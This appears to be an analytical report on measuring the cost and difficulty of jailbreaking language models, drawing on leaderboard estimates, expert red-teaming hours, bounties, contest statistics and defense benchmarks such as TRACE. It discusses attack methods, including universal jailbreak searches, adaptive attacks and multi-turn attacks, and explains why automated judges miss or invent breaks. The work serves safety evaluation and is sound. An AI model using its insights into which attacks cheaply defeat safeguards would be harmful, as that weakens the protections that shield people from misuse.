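In one of the leaderboard's sensitivity tests, the estimated cost falls when Timm and colleagues raise the threshold for a universal jailbreak from 60% of requests towards 90%. This is odd because one would expect a more reliable jailbreak to be harder to find and so more expensive.

Raising the bar for a jailbreak's success rate lowers the estimated cost, mainly because the confirmation test needs fewer requests. Success rates close to 100% vary less from sample to sample, so the attacker needs fewer requests to tell two of them apart. The sample-size formula gives 142 requests for a bar of 60%, 103 for 75% and 25 for 90%. The search takes longer because fewer variants pass the stricter test, but this adds less to the cost than the smaller tests save. Variants with measured success rates of 90% or more count as fully reliable and pass at any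 bar, and the correction for near-duplicates shrinks as weaker variants drop out.

Much of the estimated cost comes from confirming that the jailbreak works. A test that has to detect a margin of ten percentage points needs 103 requests. Narrowing the margin to five points raises that number to 441, and widening it to 20 points lowers it to 21. Timm and colleagues found that the estimated cost rises or falls roughly in proportion to the number of requests. A criminal who wants one useful answer has no reason to run a confirmation test and would stop at the first answer that looks right. Someone planning to sell a jailbreak might test it more thoroughly.

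The order of the models stayed the same in all these tests, with Grok the cheapest to break and Gemini next, but the ratio between their costs varied. Finding a first jailbreak cost 2.3 to 3.6 times as much for Gemini as for Grok, depending on the screen's settings. Measured by average spending, Gemini cost 4.8 times as much.

### What the expert added

For Grok, the expert's 500 variants produced 385 universal jailbreaks and the 1,000 random variants produced 63, so the expert's produced about 12 times as many per variant. The average cost was $58 per jailbreak. If every variant had cost the same to test, a jailbreak would have cost about $22 from the expert's variants and $275 from the random ones. The true gap is smaller because successful variants went on to the later rounds and used more of the budget.

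The expert's advantage came partly from leaving out techniques that didn't help. Timm and colleagues measured how much each technique changed the success rate among the random variants, where the techniques varied independently. The five techniques that the expert used much more often than the random search all raised the success rate. Another five that appeared only in random variants had almost no effect or lowered it. According to The Cognitive Revolution, the expert's jailbreaks also worked in more domains. Gleave thinks people are still better than automated search at recognising patterns that will generalise.

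The dollar figures exclude the expert's time and the years of experience that informed the expert's choices. For an attacker without that experience, the random search is a better guide to their prospects, though even a novice could copy techniques that others report as effective. According to the announcement, some of the building blocks came from public forums and code repositories, where a person could find them in about 15 minutes.

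The choice of pool also affects how strongly the test separates the models. The 63 random successes on Grok average 1.3% of variants per domain across the five domains. By the rule of three, a model with no successes could still have a success rate of up to 0.3%, so the random variants establish only about a fourfold difference. The expert's 385 successes average 15% per domain, compared with at most 0.6% for a model that withstood all 500 variants, so the expert pool establishes about a 26-fold difference with half as many variants. A tester who wants to compare strong safeguards would therefore learn more from another 500 expert variants than from another 1,000 random ones, although the result would describe only what this kind of expert can find.

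### Breaks that the judge missed

The judge's 23.6% miss rate matters more for a universal jailbreak than for a single answer, because the judge has to find that a variant works on 75% of requests. If the judge misses breaks at the same rate for every variant, one that works on 98% of requests will appear to work on about 75%. Many variants that work on 80% or 90% of requests would then fail the test, although they meet the leaderboard's definition.

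The miss rate was highest in biology, at 33%. At that rate, even a jailbreak that worked on every biological request would appear to succeed on only 67% and would have less than a one-in-ten chance of reaching 54 successes out of 72. The finding that Grok and Gemini had no biological jailbreaks is therefore weaker than it looks, though the high rate of blocked requests supports it.

The judge's misses probably don't fall evenly on all variants. The judge missed 27% of breaks in explosives, so if the misses were even, a perfect jailbreak would score slightly below the bar on average. The tests still found universal jailbreaks in that domain for both Grok and Gemini. The best variants may produce fuller and clearer answers, which the judge is less likely to miss. The biology sample was also small, with 60 true breaks, and the 95% confidence interval for its miss rate runs from 23% to 46%.

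Timm and colleagues argue that these errors don't affect the comparison between models, because the miss rates were similar for Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.7%) and Grok 4.3 (23.0%), an earlier version of Grok. They had no such check for the strongest models. The hand-labelled sample included 100 responses each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, predecessors of Fable and Sol, but none of the 200 was a true break, so no miss rate could be calculated. The labellers first marked five of the GPT-5.5 responses as breaks, all of which the judge had scored as failures, but a second, blind review reversed all five.

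The judge could also err in the other direction, by counting a detailed but useless answer as a break. It doesn't test whether an answer is correct, and the people who labelled the sample were red-teamers rather than weapons specialists. The Cognitive Revolution describes conflicting evidence on how common such answers are. One study found that jailbreaks reduced a model's accuracy by up to 92%, while more recent work at Anthropic found almost no loss in newer models. Gleave concludes that developers shouldn't rely on jailbroken answers being wrong.

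### Attackers who learn

Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which change the prompt in response to each refusal. They did so because each attack requires a new search against the live model, and repeating that search for so many variants and requests would be too expensive. That is a reasonable choice for a tester, but a real attacker needs to run the search only once.

The omission matters most for the models with the best results. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can be especially effective against strong safeguards, where fixed prompts stop making progress. The leaderboard's search missed the universal jailbreak that AI Frontiers reported for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Cognitive Revolution, a determined expert needs weeks to break models from OpenAI or Anthropic. Most of the cost of that work is labour, which a figure based on model fees doesn't include.

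Timm and colleagues write that the estimates assume an attacker with FAR.AI's own tools, and that for anyone else the figures show relative difficulty rather than an absolute price. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* also warns that the figures aren't market prices. It presents the test as a minimum standard, so a good result doesn't certify a model as secure. The ranking holds up well as a measure of relative difficulty, at least for attackers who use fixed prompts, but the $14,200 estimate can't show whether a terrorist group could afford a jailbreak.

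Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind, said the results "should not be interpreted as a comprehensive assessment" of Gemini's safety, because some jailbreaks are more serious than others. The leaderboard does treat all universal jailbreaks within a domain as equal. But it also requires specific, relevant answers to at least 54 requests, so Shah's objection doesn't explain why the same variants failed on Fable and Sol. Anthropic spokesperson Michael Aciman credited the company's sustained investment in safeguards.

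The first version of the leaderboard covered only closed models. The Cognitive Revolution reports that FAR.AI had never needed more than a few hours to break a leading open-weight model and planned a separate section for such models. FAR.AI later tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but gave success rates instead of dollar costs. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but gave harmful help on up to 99.4% with one short, reusable piece of text. An attacker who already knows such a text avoids the cost of searching through 1,500 variants.

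Newer closed models also have published safeguard scores, but in a different unit. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, reports the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For requests about chemical weapons, its November 2026 results were 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. These figures can't be converted into the cost of a universal jailbreak. A 5.7% success rate could come from one attack in 18 that works on nearly every request, or from many attacks that each work on a few, and only in the first case would an attacker have a jailbreak they could reuse across most requests.

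## What do expert hours and bounty payments measure?

The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) records how long its red-teamers take to find a universal jailbreak, which accounts for labour that a cost based on model fees leaves out. Its best-known result, in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the first and more than 7 hours to break the second, about 40 times as long.

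### Ten minutes and seven hours

Both tests used requests for help with biological misuse, one of the subjects developers safeguard most heavily. The expert had to find a single attack that made the model comply with a high share of requests it was supposed to refuse. Compliance alone doesn't show that an answer is correct or that a novice could use it. But UK AISI reports that its universal jailbreaks get answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

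The expert broke the first model by finding and applying a jailbreak that was already public, but had to develop a new one for the second. The 10 minutes therefore leave out the time spent devising the public jailbreak. If that took 5 hours, the total labour would be a little over 5 hours for the first model and 7 for the second, a ratio of about 1.4. The 40-fold figure still fairly describes what attackers faced at the time, because they could use public jailbreaks without having to devise them. It would fall sharply if someone published the new jailbreak before the developer had blocked it.

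One measured time for each of two models is also very little data. Suppose the expert is equally likely to succeed in every minute of work, the constant hazard that Littlewood and colleagues considered. If the two models are equally hard to break, the chance that the second takes at least *x* times as long as the first is 1/(1 + *x*), or 1 in 43 for a 42-fold gap. A gap at least that wide in the other direction is equally likely, so two equally hard models would produce one about once in every 21 comparisons. On the same assumption, the 95% confidence interval for the true ratio runs from just above 1 to about 1,600.

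Real search times may vary less than that. Even so, UK AISI chose this pair to illustrate progress after studying more than 30 systems, so it is likely to show more progress than a random pair would. The change in method is better evidence of improvement than the ratio, because a known attack was enough to break the first model and the second required a new one.

The UK government's press release *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* calls the result a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations. UK AISI doesn't name the models or say whether the same company made both, so part of the gap may be a difference between companies. Davies, who presented the same figures in the talk on jailbreaks, called time "a pretty rough metric" and said the team was working on better ones.

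The talk also reported gaps nearly as large that did not reflect change over time. One model took about 5 hours to break for biological requests but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests, a 30-fold difference. Recent models from different providers took from 30 minutes to 5 hours. UK AISI adds that open-weight models took about as long to break as the less well defended closed ones. The choice of domain and provider could therefore make progress look rapid or absent.

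More capable models were not reliably harder to break. UK AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, with how well they resisted attacks from a public contest run with Gray Swan. The R² was 0.097, so differences in GPQA scores accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies described the trend as positive but small, and credited most of the improvement in safeguards to companies' investment in filters and safety training. But the contest measured resistance by attack success rates, so the result is only indirect evidence about expert hours.

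### Times for newer models

Some expert-hour figures for newer models come from system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with a model. OpenAI reports that UK AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours of expert red-teaming. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including long tasks in which the model operates software. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented UK AISI from checking the final version. The six-hour figure therefore applies only to the safeguards before that update.

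UK AISI's experts had similar success with the next model, GPT-5.6. According to the cybersecurity website Penligent, OpenAI's system card reports that they found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. OpenAI blocked the attacks they reported, but UK AISI expected further work to uncover similar ones.

FAR.AI needed far less time for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model. Its *Security Stress Test* estimates about 15 minutes of attacker effort for a jailbreak that succeeded on every request. Somebody had already published the jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model, so the estimate again covers the time to reuse an attack rather than invent one.

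| Model | Tester | Domain | Access | Time to a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model in the 2025 comparison | UK AISI | Biology | Not stated | 10 minutes (public jailbreak) |
| Second model in the 2025 comparison | UK AISI | Biology | Not stated | More than 7 hours |
| GPT-5.5 | UK AISI | Cyber | Pre-release, including a version with reduced refusals | 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6 | UK AISI | Cyber | Pre-release | Hours, for some |
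| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | FAR.AI | All domains tested | Public interface | About 15 minutes (public jailbreak) |

A few hours of skilled work may well be cheaper than trying hundreds of prepared variants. The leaderboard's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is more than $14,200 in model fees, enough to pay an expert for 71 hours at an assumed $200 an hour. The leaderboard tested the released model, after OpenAI had blocked the reported attacks, so its result doesn't conflict with the expert times above.

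Experts don't always succeed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to get the model to do something OpenAI's policies forbid, and OpenAI rated its severity partly by how much of the model's ability survived. The result is censored, meaning that the teams stopped before they succeeded, and a reader would need to know how many hours each team worked to set a lower limit on the effort required. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company added protections against them.

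Developers also publish the total time that people or machines spent searching for attacks. These totals don't measure how soon a search first succeeded, so they aren't the minimum effort needed to break a safeguard. One part of OpenAI's automated search on GPT-6 Astra used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to running one A100 chip for about 23 years. That figure includes the target model's computation but not that of the models that wrote the attacks. For GPT-5, SC Media quotes an OpenAI spokesperson's figure of about 5,000 hours of red-teaming, and adds that at least three groups claimed jailbreaks after the release. According to Davies, UK AISI was among the testers who found attacks on GPT-5.

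### What an hour includes

Expert hours capture judgement that FLOPs and calls to the target leave out. A skilled red-teamer can often tell from a few refusals that an approach is hopeless, while an automated search may make thousands of calls trying it. Someone with a good idea may need very little computation. Counting calls would make that attack look easy, although few people could have thought of it.

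The number of hours also depends on what the expert learned beforehand. Davies's team had worked on jailbreaks for two years by the time of the talk. Suppose a team spends 2,000 hours developing techniques, then uses them to break 20 models in 7 hours each. Including development, it spends an average of 107 hours per model. An attacker who starts from nothing and wants to break only one model can't spread the preparation over many models. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than its expert's 7 hours to develop a similar attack.

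Anthropic tries to separate these kinds of effort in its draft scale for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks, which it published for Claude Fable 5. One score covers how easily an attacker could obtain the jailbreak. A public technique gets the maximum, and one that takes months of specialist work gets zero. Another, like the smartcard evaluators' score for exploitation, covers the effort and skill needed to turn a known jailbreak into a working attack. The other two cover how much the jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing abilities and how many tasks it works on.

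The score for obtaining a jailbreak still mixes how hard a technique is to discover with whether it has been kept secret. A technique also gets zero if a trusted person has found it and kept it confidential, which keeps that person's version out of circulation but doesn't make the technique any harder for somebody else to discover.

### Why the hours are hard to reproduce

An expert can't discover the same jailbreak twice, so repeating a test requires another expert, whose skills and knowledge will differ. The model may also have changed by then, since developers usually try to block what the first tester found.

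More data would help and need not be very expensive. If the hazard is constant, the average time from *k* independent breaks has a relative standard error of 1/√*k*. Eleven breaks would reduce it to about 30% and, at 7 hours each, take 77 hours of work. It would be harder to find eleven experts who haven't shared ideas and to keep the safeguards unchanged until all of them have finished. Testers would also have to set a time limit in advance and count anyone who reached it without a break as a censored result.

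Trends are harder to interpret because attackers learn between models. Davies said that each time defenders made progress, the Institute's attackers developed more sophisticated methods. The team attacking a later model is therefore better prepared, so the increase in hours understates how much the safeguards have improved. The 2025 comparison has this bias, but it also counts a public jailbreak as 10 minutes of work, which overstates the improvement. Two measurements are not enough to show which bias is larger.

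Testers who get help from the developer need fewer hours than an outsider would. During tests of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave UK AISI unreleased prototypes, its internal policy guidance and versions of the model with some guardrails removed. The testers could also read the reasoning of the system that monitored conversations, and OpenAI switched off selected protections so they could attack one part at a time. An ordinary customer sees only a refusal or a blocked answer, and may lose the account after several. This difference in access may explain part of the gap between UK AISI's times of several hours and the weeks that Gleave thinks a determined expert needs.

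The private teams that tested GPT-6 Astra also had advantages over a customer. OpenAI told them which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attempt, and some had worked on several earlier launches. Their failure to find a qualifying jailbreak is therefore stronger evidence for the safeguards, but if they had found one, the time they took would have been a less reliable estimate of how long a real attacker would need.

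Safeguards can even change during a test. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early version of the model that, with the separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. The versions with full production safeguards had refused throughout. A single time to break "GPT-6.2 Astra" would mean little unless the tester also reported which version was attacked and which protections were on.

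AI assistance changes what an expert hour measures. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An expert can spend a few minutes starting such a search and leave it to run unattended, perhaps using a great deal of computation. Testers who report hours should therefore also report which tools they used and how much computation those tools required.

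### What an unclaimed prize proves

A bounty lets experts decide whether a jailbreak is worth their time. For language models, an unclaimed bounty gives only a weak version of Schechter's lower limit on the cost of breaking a safeguard.

Suppose a company offers $10,000 for a universal jailbreak, and an expert values an hour of work at $150. The prize would pay for about 67 hours if the expert were certain to win it, but the expert may fail, a rival may get there first, or the company may reject the claim. If the expert puts the chance of being paid at one in five, the prize has an expected value of $2,000, which justifies about 13 hours of work.

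Now suppose that three experts each try for 13 hours and then give up. If a jailbreak takes 40 hours to find on average, with a constant hazard rate, their combined 39 hours will fail 38% of the time. The $10,000 prize would then go unclaimed even though the average break costs $6,000 (40 hours at $150 an hour). These figures are invented, but they illustrate why a company should report how many people tried and for how long, because the size of the prize mostly indicates how much effort it might have attracted.

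The company also decides what counts as a break. Anthropic invites researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have broken the model shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. A strict definition can be reasonable, because Fable's filters deliberately block many low-risk requests as a safety margin, and getting past one of those blocks may do little harm. But with a stricter definition, an unclaimed prize is evidence about fewer kinds of misuse.

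A prize that someone claims is also a poor measure of labour. Gray Swan has paid more than $1 million over 19 public contests, which drew 8.5 million conversations. That comes to about 12 cents per conversation, or roughly $7 an hour if each lasted one minute. Experts with other options would rarely work for that. Some contestants presumably take part for practice, reputation or fun, and a criminal who wanted to hire them would have to pay more.

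### From breaks to attempts

Contests produce far more attempts than single expert tests can. The 4,508 people in Gray Swan's contest of November 16 to 27, 2026, sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models and achieved 157,308 breaks. Gray Swan counts each message as an attempt. The table converts the success rates into average attempts per break.

| Model | Breaks per attempt | Attempts per break |
|---|---|---|
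| GPT-6.1 Terra (hardest to break) | 0.3% | about 330 |
| All models together | 2.8% | about 36 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (easiest to break) | 11.4% | about 9 |

The figure for GPT-6.1 Terra is imprecise because 0.3% is rounded. The true rate could be from 0.25% to 0.35%, which corresponds to 400 to 286 attempts.

Only 1,179 entrants, just over a quarter, broke any model, so an average of 36 attempts per break doesn't mean that a typical person succeeds after 36 messages. Entrants sent an average of 1,264 messages each. If every message had the same 2.8% chance of success, anyone who sent that many would almost certainly have broken a model. The unsuccessful entrants must have sent far fewer messages, been much less skilled, or both.

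The successful entrants averaged 133 breaks each, and many of them probably reused what had already worked. Reuse lowers the number of attempts per break but doesn't make the first break easier to find. Dividing all 5.7 million messages by the 1,179 successful entrants gives about 4,800 messages per person. This is a rough upper limit on the number needed for a first break, because it includes messages sent after that break. The contest totals therefore leave a wide range for that number, from 36 to 4,800 messages.

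Counting messages also makes long conversations look inefficient. If an attacker needs ten messages to lead a model towards a harmful answer, the contest records ten attempts and at most one break. An attacker who puts the whole request into a single message may spend just as long writing it, but the contest records only one attempt.

If each message took a minute, a break would take about nine minutes on Nemotron and five and a half hours on GPT-6.1 Terra. Those times are similar to UK AISI's, but they are for a different task. A contest break can be a single harmful answer, while UK AISI's experts had to find one method that worked across many requests. Gray Swan also hides the models' names from contestants, so they can't start with a jailbreak known to work on a particular model, as a real attacker would.

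## Do cost figures rank defenses fairly?

Contestants can try anything, but an automated test covers only the attacks on its list. Which of two models looks harder to break can therefore depend on the list, much as whether TAP or best-of-N looks like the stronger attack depends on the budget. The table below compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with the smaller of its two gpt-oss models, using results from He and colleagues on 200 HarmBench requests. Each figure is the number of calls to the target model per success, for the attack on the list that needed the fewest.

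| Attacks on the list | gpt-oss-20b | GPT-4o | Harder to break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | 40 | 118 | GPT-4o |
| Best-of-N and TAP | 40 | 32 | gpt-oss-20b |
| Best-of-N, TAP and ReNeLLM | 3.2 | 3.9 | GPT-4o |

GPT-4o looks about three times as hard to break as gpt-oss-20b until the tester adds the TAP attack, which needs 32 calls per success on GPT-4o and 106 on gpt-oss-20b. Adding ReNeLLM makes GPT-4o look slightly harder to break again and cuts both models' figures by about 90%, though these counts exclude ReNeLLM's many calls to a helper model.

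An attacker who can choose freely will use the cheapest attack that works. If c(D, a) is the cost of breaking defense D with attack a, the true cost to break D is

C(D) = the minimum of c(D, a) over all possible attacks a.

A tester can only find the cheapest attack on the list, so, sampling error aside, the measured cost is never below C(D). Each new attack either lowers the measured cost or leaves it unchanged. Two upper limits don't show which defense costs more to break. If tests put defense A at $1,000 and defense B at $100, an untested attack might still break A for $50. The finding that B is weak is more certain, because a known attack already breaks it for $100.

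### Cost as a multiple of the undefended cost

The multiples that *TRACE* reports allow comparisons between attacks that count effort in different units. Its Defense Robustness Index (DRI) is the cost per success with a defense divided by the cost per success without one. If b is the average effort per request, the index has two factors:

DRI = (b with defense / b without) × (ASR without / ASR with defense).

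The first factor shows how much longer the attacker searches, and the second how much less often the search succeeds.

The defense, also called TRACE, trains a model to review the whole conversation before each reply. The model lists signs of manipulation, weighs an innocent and a hostile reading of the user's intent, and then answers fully, answers cautiously or refuses. The researchers compared it with six other defenses for Llama 3.1 8B. Self-Reminder adds safety instructions to the prompt, LLaMA Guard 3 screens the model's answers, and NBF filters out turns that seem to steer the conversation towards harm. X-Guard, Red-Queen-Guard and STAIR rely on extra safety training. The researchers tested every defense against seven attacks, using 120 harmful requests for each attack. All seven attacks spread a request over several turns. The table gives the index for each combination of attack and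 defense.

| Attack | Self-Reminder | LLaMA Guard 3 | X-Guard | Red-Queen-Guard | NBF | STAIR | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | 1.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 6.4 |
| Crescendo | 3.7 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 8.1 | 5.2 |
| ActorAttack | 4.1 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 4.8 | 11.9 |
| Chain-of-Attacks | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 1.1 | 4.6 | 11.5 |
| ICON | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 31.3 | 1.6 | 121.9 |
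| FITD | 2.9 | 4.8 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 5.3 | 6.5 |
| AMA | 2.3 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 3.1 |

Dividing an attack's cost with a defense by its cost without one cancels the unit, whether that is turns, attempts or rounds of search. But the result still depends on the attack. NBF multiplies the cost of ICON by 31 and the cost of Crescendo by only 1.5, while STAIR multiplies them by 1.6 and 8.1 respectively. A tester who ran only ICON would therefore rank NBF above STAIR, and one who ran only Crescendo would rank it below.

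The index also can't show which attack takes the fewest calls once the defense is in place. Suppose attack P takes 2 calls per success without the defense and 60 with it, while attack Q takes 20 without it and 40 with it. The indexes are 30 and 2. The attacker switches from P to Q, so the minimum number of calls per success rises from 2 to 40, a factor of 20. If Q had taken 3 calls without the defense and 6 with it, the indexes would still be 30 and 2, but the minimum would only have tripled, from 2 calls to 6.

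A defense raises the lowest attack cost in any set of attacks by a factor between its smallest and largest index for those attacks, as long as a unit of effort costs the attacker the same with and without the defense. For TRACE and these seven attacks, that factor is between 3.1 and 121.9. The smallest index is safer to quote, and ranking by it changes the order of the other defenses. NBF has the second-highest average index, at 6.4, almost entirely because of ICON. Its smallest index is only 1.1, lower than the 1.7 for Self-Reminder, a defense that only adds instructions.

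Most of each TRACE figure comes from the success rate. On Crescendo, the defense cut the success rate from 74.2% to 14.2%, and this 5.2-fold drop accounts for the whole index. Effort per request rose most on Chain-of-Attacks, about 2.5-fold. It can't rise much further because each attack has a low cap, such as three attempts for ActorAttack. The index therefore adds fairly little to the ordinary comparison of success rates.

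### Very low success rates

The highest index in the table, 121.9, comes from two breaks in 120 requests. One break would have given an index of roughly 240, and no breaks would have given an infinite one. An earlier version of TRACE, before its final stage of training, allowed three breaks and had an index of 82.9. The 95% confidence interval for two breaks in 120 requests is about 0.2% to 5.9%, which corresponds to an index between 34 and 1,000.

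Even a test with no breaks in 120 requests would support a lower figure than the one *TRACE* reports. The rule of three would put the upper limit on the attack success rate at 2.5%, so a careful tester could claim only that the index is above about 83. Testers should therefore publish the number of breaks next to the index and treat a result of zero breaks as censored.

A defense can also become expensive to break by refusing harmless requests. A model that refused everything would have an infinite cost to break but would be useless. TRACE reports results for a variant trained with a simpler reward and without examples of harmless requests on sensitive subjects. X-Teaming broke this variant on only 0.8% of requests, compared with 20.8% for the final version. But the variant refused 36.7% of the prompts in a test of harmless requests, while the final version refused 7.0%. STAIR, the strongest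 of the other defenses by average success rate, fully answered only 44.1% of the same prompts. Cost figures rank defenses fairly only when the defenses answer harmless requests at about the same rate.

### Attacks designed for one defense

*TRACE* tests its defense against seven attacks, five of which also supplied conversations for training it, although the test used different requests. Those five attacks had an average success rate of 12.5%, compared with about 20% for FITD and AMA, which the defense had not seen. None of the seven was designed specifically to defeat TRACE, and the researchers acknowledge that an attacker who knew its list of warning signs could write prompts to avoid them.

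In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) overcame 12 published defenses with adaptive attacks, though most of the defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. A defense tested with fixed attacks may therefore look expensive to break only because those attacks were suited to a different defense. If adapting an attack raises its success rate from 1% to 90% and the cost per request stays the same, the cost per success falls 90-fold.

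A fixed set of attacks can also favour new or unusual defenses. The set probably includes attacks designed to beat widely used defenses but none designed to beat a defense published last month, so the new defense may rank higher because nobody has studied it yet.

In their 2025 study, Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker ample computing power because they wanted to know whether each of the 12 defenses could be broken, not how much effort that took. Their result therefore doesn't show that the defenses were cheap to break. Adapting an attack to a defense also has a design cost, which the attacker incurs once and can spread over many answers. To compare defenses fairly, researchers would give the same team equal time and computation to attack each one, and report the design cost separately from the running cost.

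### One attack, many settings

Most attacks have settings, and a poor choice can make a weak defense look expensive to break. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple and colleagues tested 36 combinations of settings for bijection learning, an attack that teaches the target a code and then makes the request in that code. They tried each combination on 100 requests, drawing one response per request. On Mistral 7B, the best combination succeeded on 81% of requests, while the average across combinations was 16%.

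They summarise the gap with a Variant Sensitivity Measure (VSM):

VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR.

When each try takes one call, an attacker who picks settings at random needs 1/(1 − VSM) times as many calls per success as one who knows the best combination. On Mistral, where VSM is 0.80, that is about five times as many, or 6.3 calls instead of 1.2.

The measure depends partly on how many useless combinations the tester includes. Fifteen of the 36 combinations never worked on Mistral. Without them, the average success rate would be 27% and the measure would fall to 0.66, although the attacker's options would be no different. Union coverage, the other statistic Maple and colleagues propose, doesn't have this problem. It is the share of requests that at least one combination breaks, and it was 100% on Mistral.

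Breaking a larger share of requests can take more calls per success. With PAIR, the best of three templates broke 69% of requests to Mistral within three rounds, and at least one of the three broke 88%. Running all three in full takes nine calls per request instead of three, so the number of calls per success rises from 4.3 to 10.2.

Changing an attack's settings can reverse which of two models takes more calls to break. At one level of encoding, bijection learning needed an average of 17 calls per success on Llama 3.1 8B and 33 on the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. At another level, it needed about 10 on Llama and 2.5 on Qwen. An attacker would look for the settings that suit the target, so a tester should tune the attack separately for each defense.

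### False breaks

Errors by the judge can make strong defenses look alike. If a judge wrongly marks 2.3% of failed attempts as breaks, and these errors are independent, it will report a false break within 100 attempts about 90% of the time. A tester who stops at the false break records a cost for breaking a defense that held.

The judge's errors affect measured costs differently depending on how strong the defense is. Let p be the probability that an attempt succeeds. If the judge catches 76.4% of true breaks, as the one in FAR.AI's leaderboard did, and wrongly reports a break in 2.3% of failed attempts, it reports a break with probability 0.764p + 0.023(1 − p). The table shows the result for four levels of p.

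| True attempts per break | Attempts per reported break | Reported breaks that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 79% |
| 100 | 33 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 42 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 43 | 0.3% |

With this judge, no defense can appear to take more than 1/0.023, or about 43, attempts to break. The strongest of the four is ten times as hard to break as the next, but the test doesn't distinguish the two.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides evidence that false breaks are common. It collected human labels for 6,642 responses that an automated judge had marked as harmful, from five attacks on four open-weight models. By the paper's counts, people agreed with the judge in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. The paper prints the percentages the other way round, but it also notes that the lowest harm rating was the most common, which fits the counts. Four other judges did little better than chance on a balanced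 sample of these responses. They would probably do better on ordinary output, because the sample contained only responses that one judge had already marked as harmful.

Attacks that make many attempts gain the most from false breaks. In one comparison in the same study, best-of-N appeared to be the most successful attack but had the lowest success rate after correcting for false breaks. Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar effect when they sent 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2 a hundred times each. A judge that looked for refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as broken, while a language-model judge counted 25.

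If a judge makes different errors on different models, it can also create a difference where none exists. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of true breaks that the judge catches, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly marks as breaks. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The measured rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%. Those figures imply that the judge catches 76% of breaks and wrongly flags 16% of failures on the first system, compared with 90% and 30% on the second. At one call per request, the first system appears to cost 2.2 calls per success and the second 1.7, when the true figure for both is 2.

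Something similar has happened with real models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which two judges often mistook one kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely did so with other models. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that uses a fixed story template. It succeeded on 78% of requests to Vicuna and 72% to Qwen3 according to the refusal-phrase judge, but on 32% and 50% according to the language-model judge, which reversed the models' ranking.

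To reduce false breaks, *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes counting a break only if several separate calls to the judge all classify the answer as harmful. If errors were independent, three calls would cut a false-break rate of 2.3% to about 0.001%. They would also reduce the share of true breaks caught from 76% to 45%, which would inflate the measured cost. In practice, a judge that misclassifies an answer once may well do so again. Adding different judges doesn't solve the problem either, because *A Coin Flip for Safety* found requests on which judges agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong.

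That study recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first. It also suggests multiplying the success rate by the share of flagged responses that are real breaks. This correction is rough, because a request that the tester abandoned after a false break might have yielded a real one later.

The most reliable remedy is to have a person check each reported break and resume the attack if the break was false. For 200 requests with 100 attempts each and no true breaks, a 2.3% error rate would mean reading about 460 of the 20,000 responses. The tester could also use these checks to estimate the false-break rate for each model and attack.

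### What has to match

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing success rates, and both apply equally to costs. The first, conceptual coherence, requires that the underlying quantities be worth comparing. A medical trial would fail this condition if it compared two-year survival under one treatment with three-year survival under another, no matter how many patients it enrolled. The second, measurement validity, requires that the published numbers accurately reflect those quantities.

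Nguyen and colleagues show how easily the first condition can fail. On Vicuna, an attack that rewrites prompts led the story-template attack by 32 percentage points when it could draw up to 25 responses per request and the template attack could draw only one. When both could draw up to five, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. The researchers also cut the number of parallel searches from five to one, so the response limit may not explain the whole change.

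The target's sampling settings also affect the cost figure. Chouldechova and colleagues drew 49 responses per request from two Llama 2 models at each of many settings. The success rate for a single response stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, where the model's choice of words is most random. But the chance of at least one success in 49 rose steadily with temperature. Two laboratories testing the same model at different temperatures could therefore measure the same success rate for one attempt and still publish different costs.

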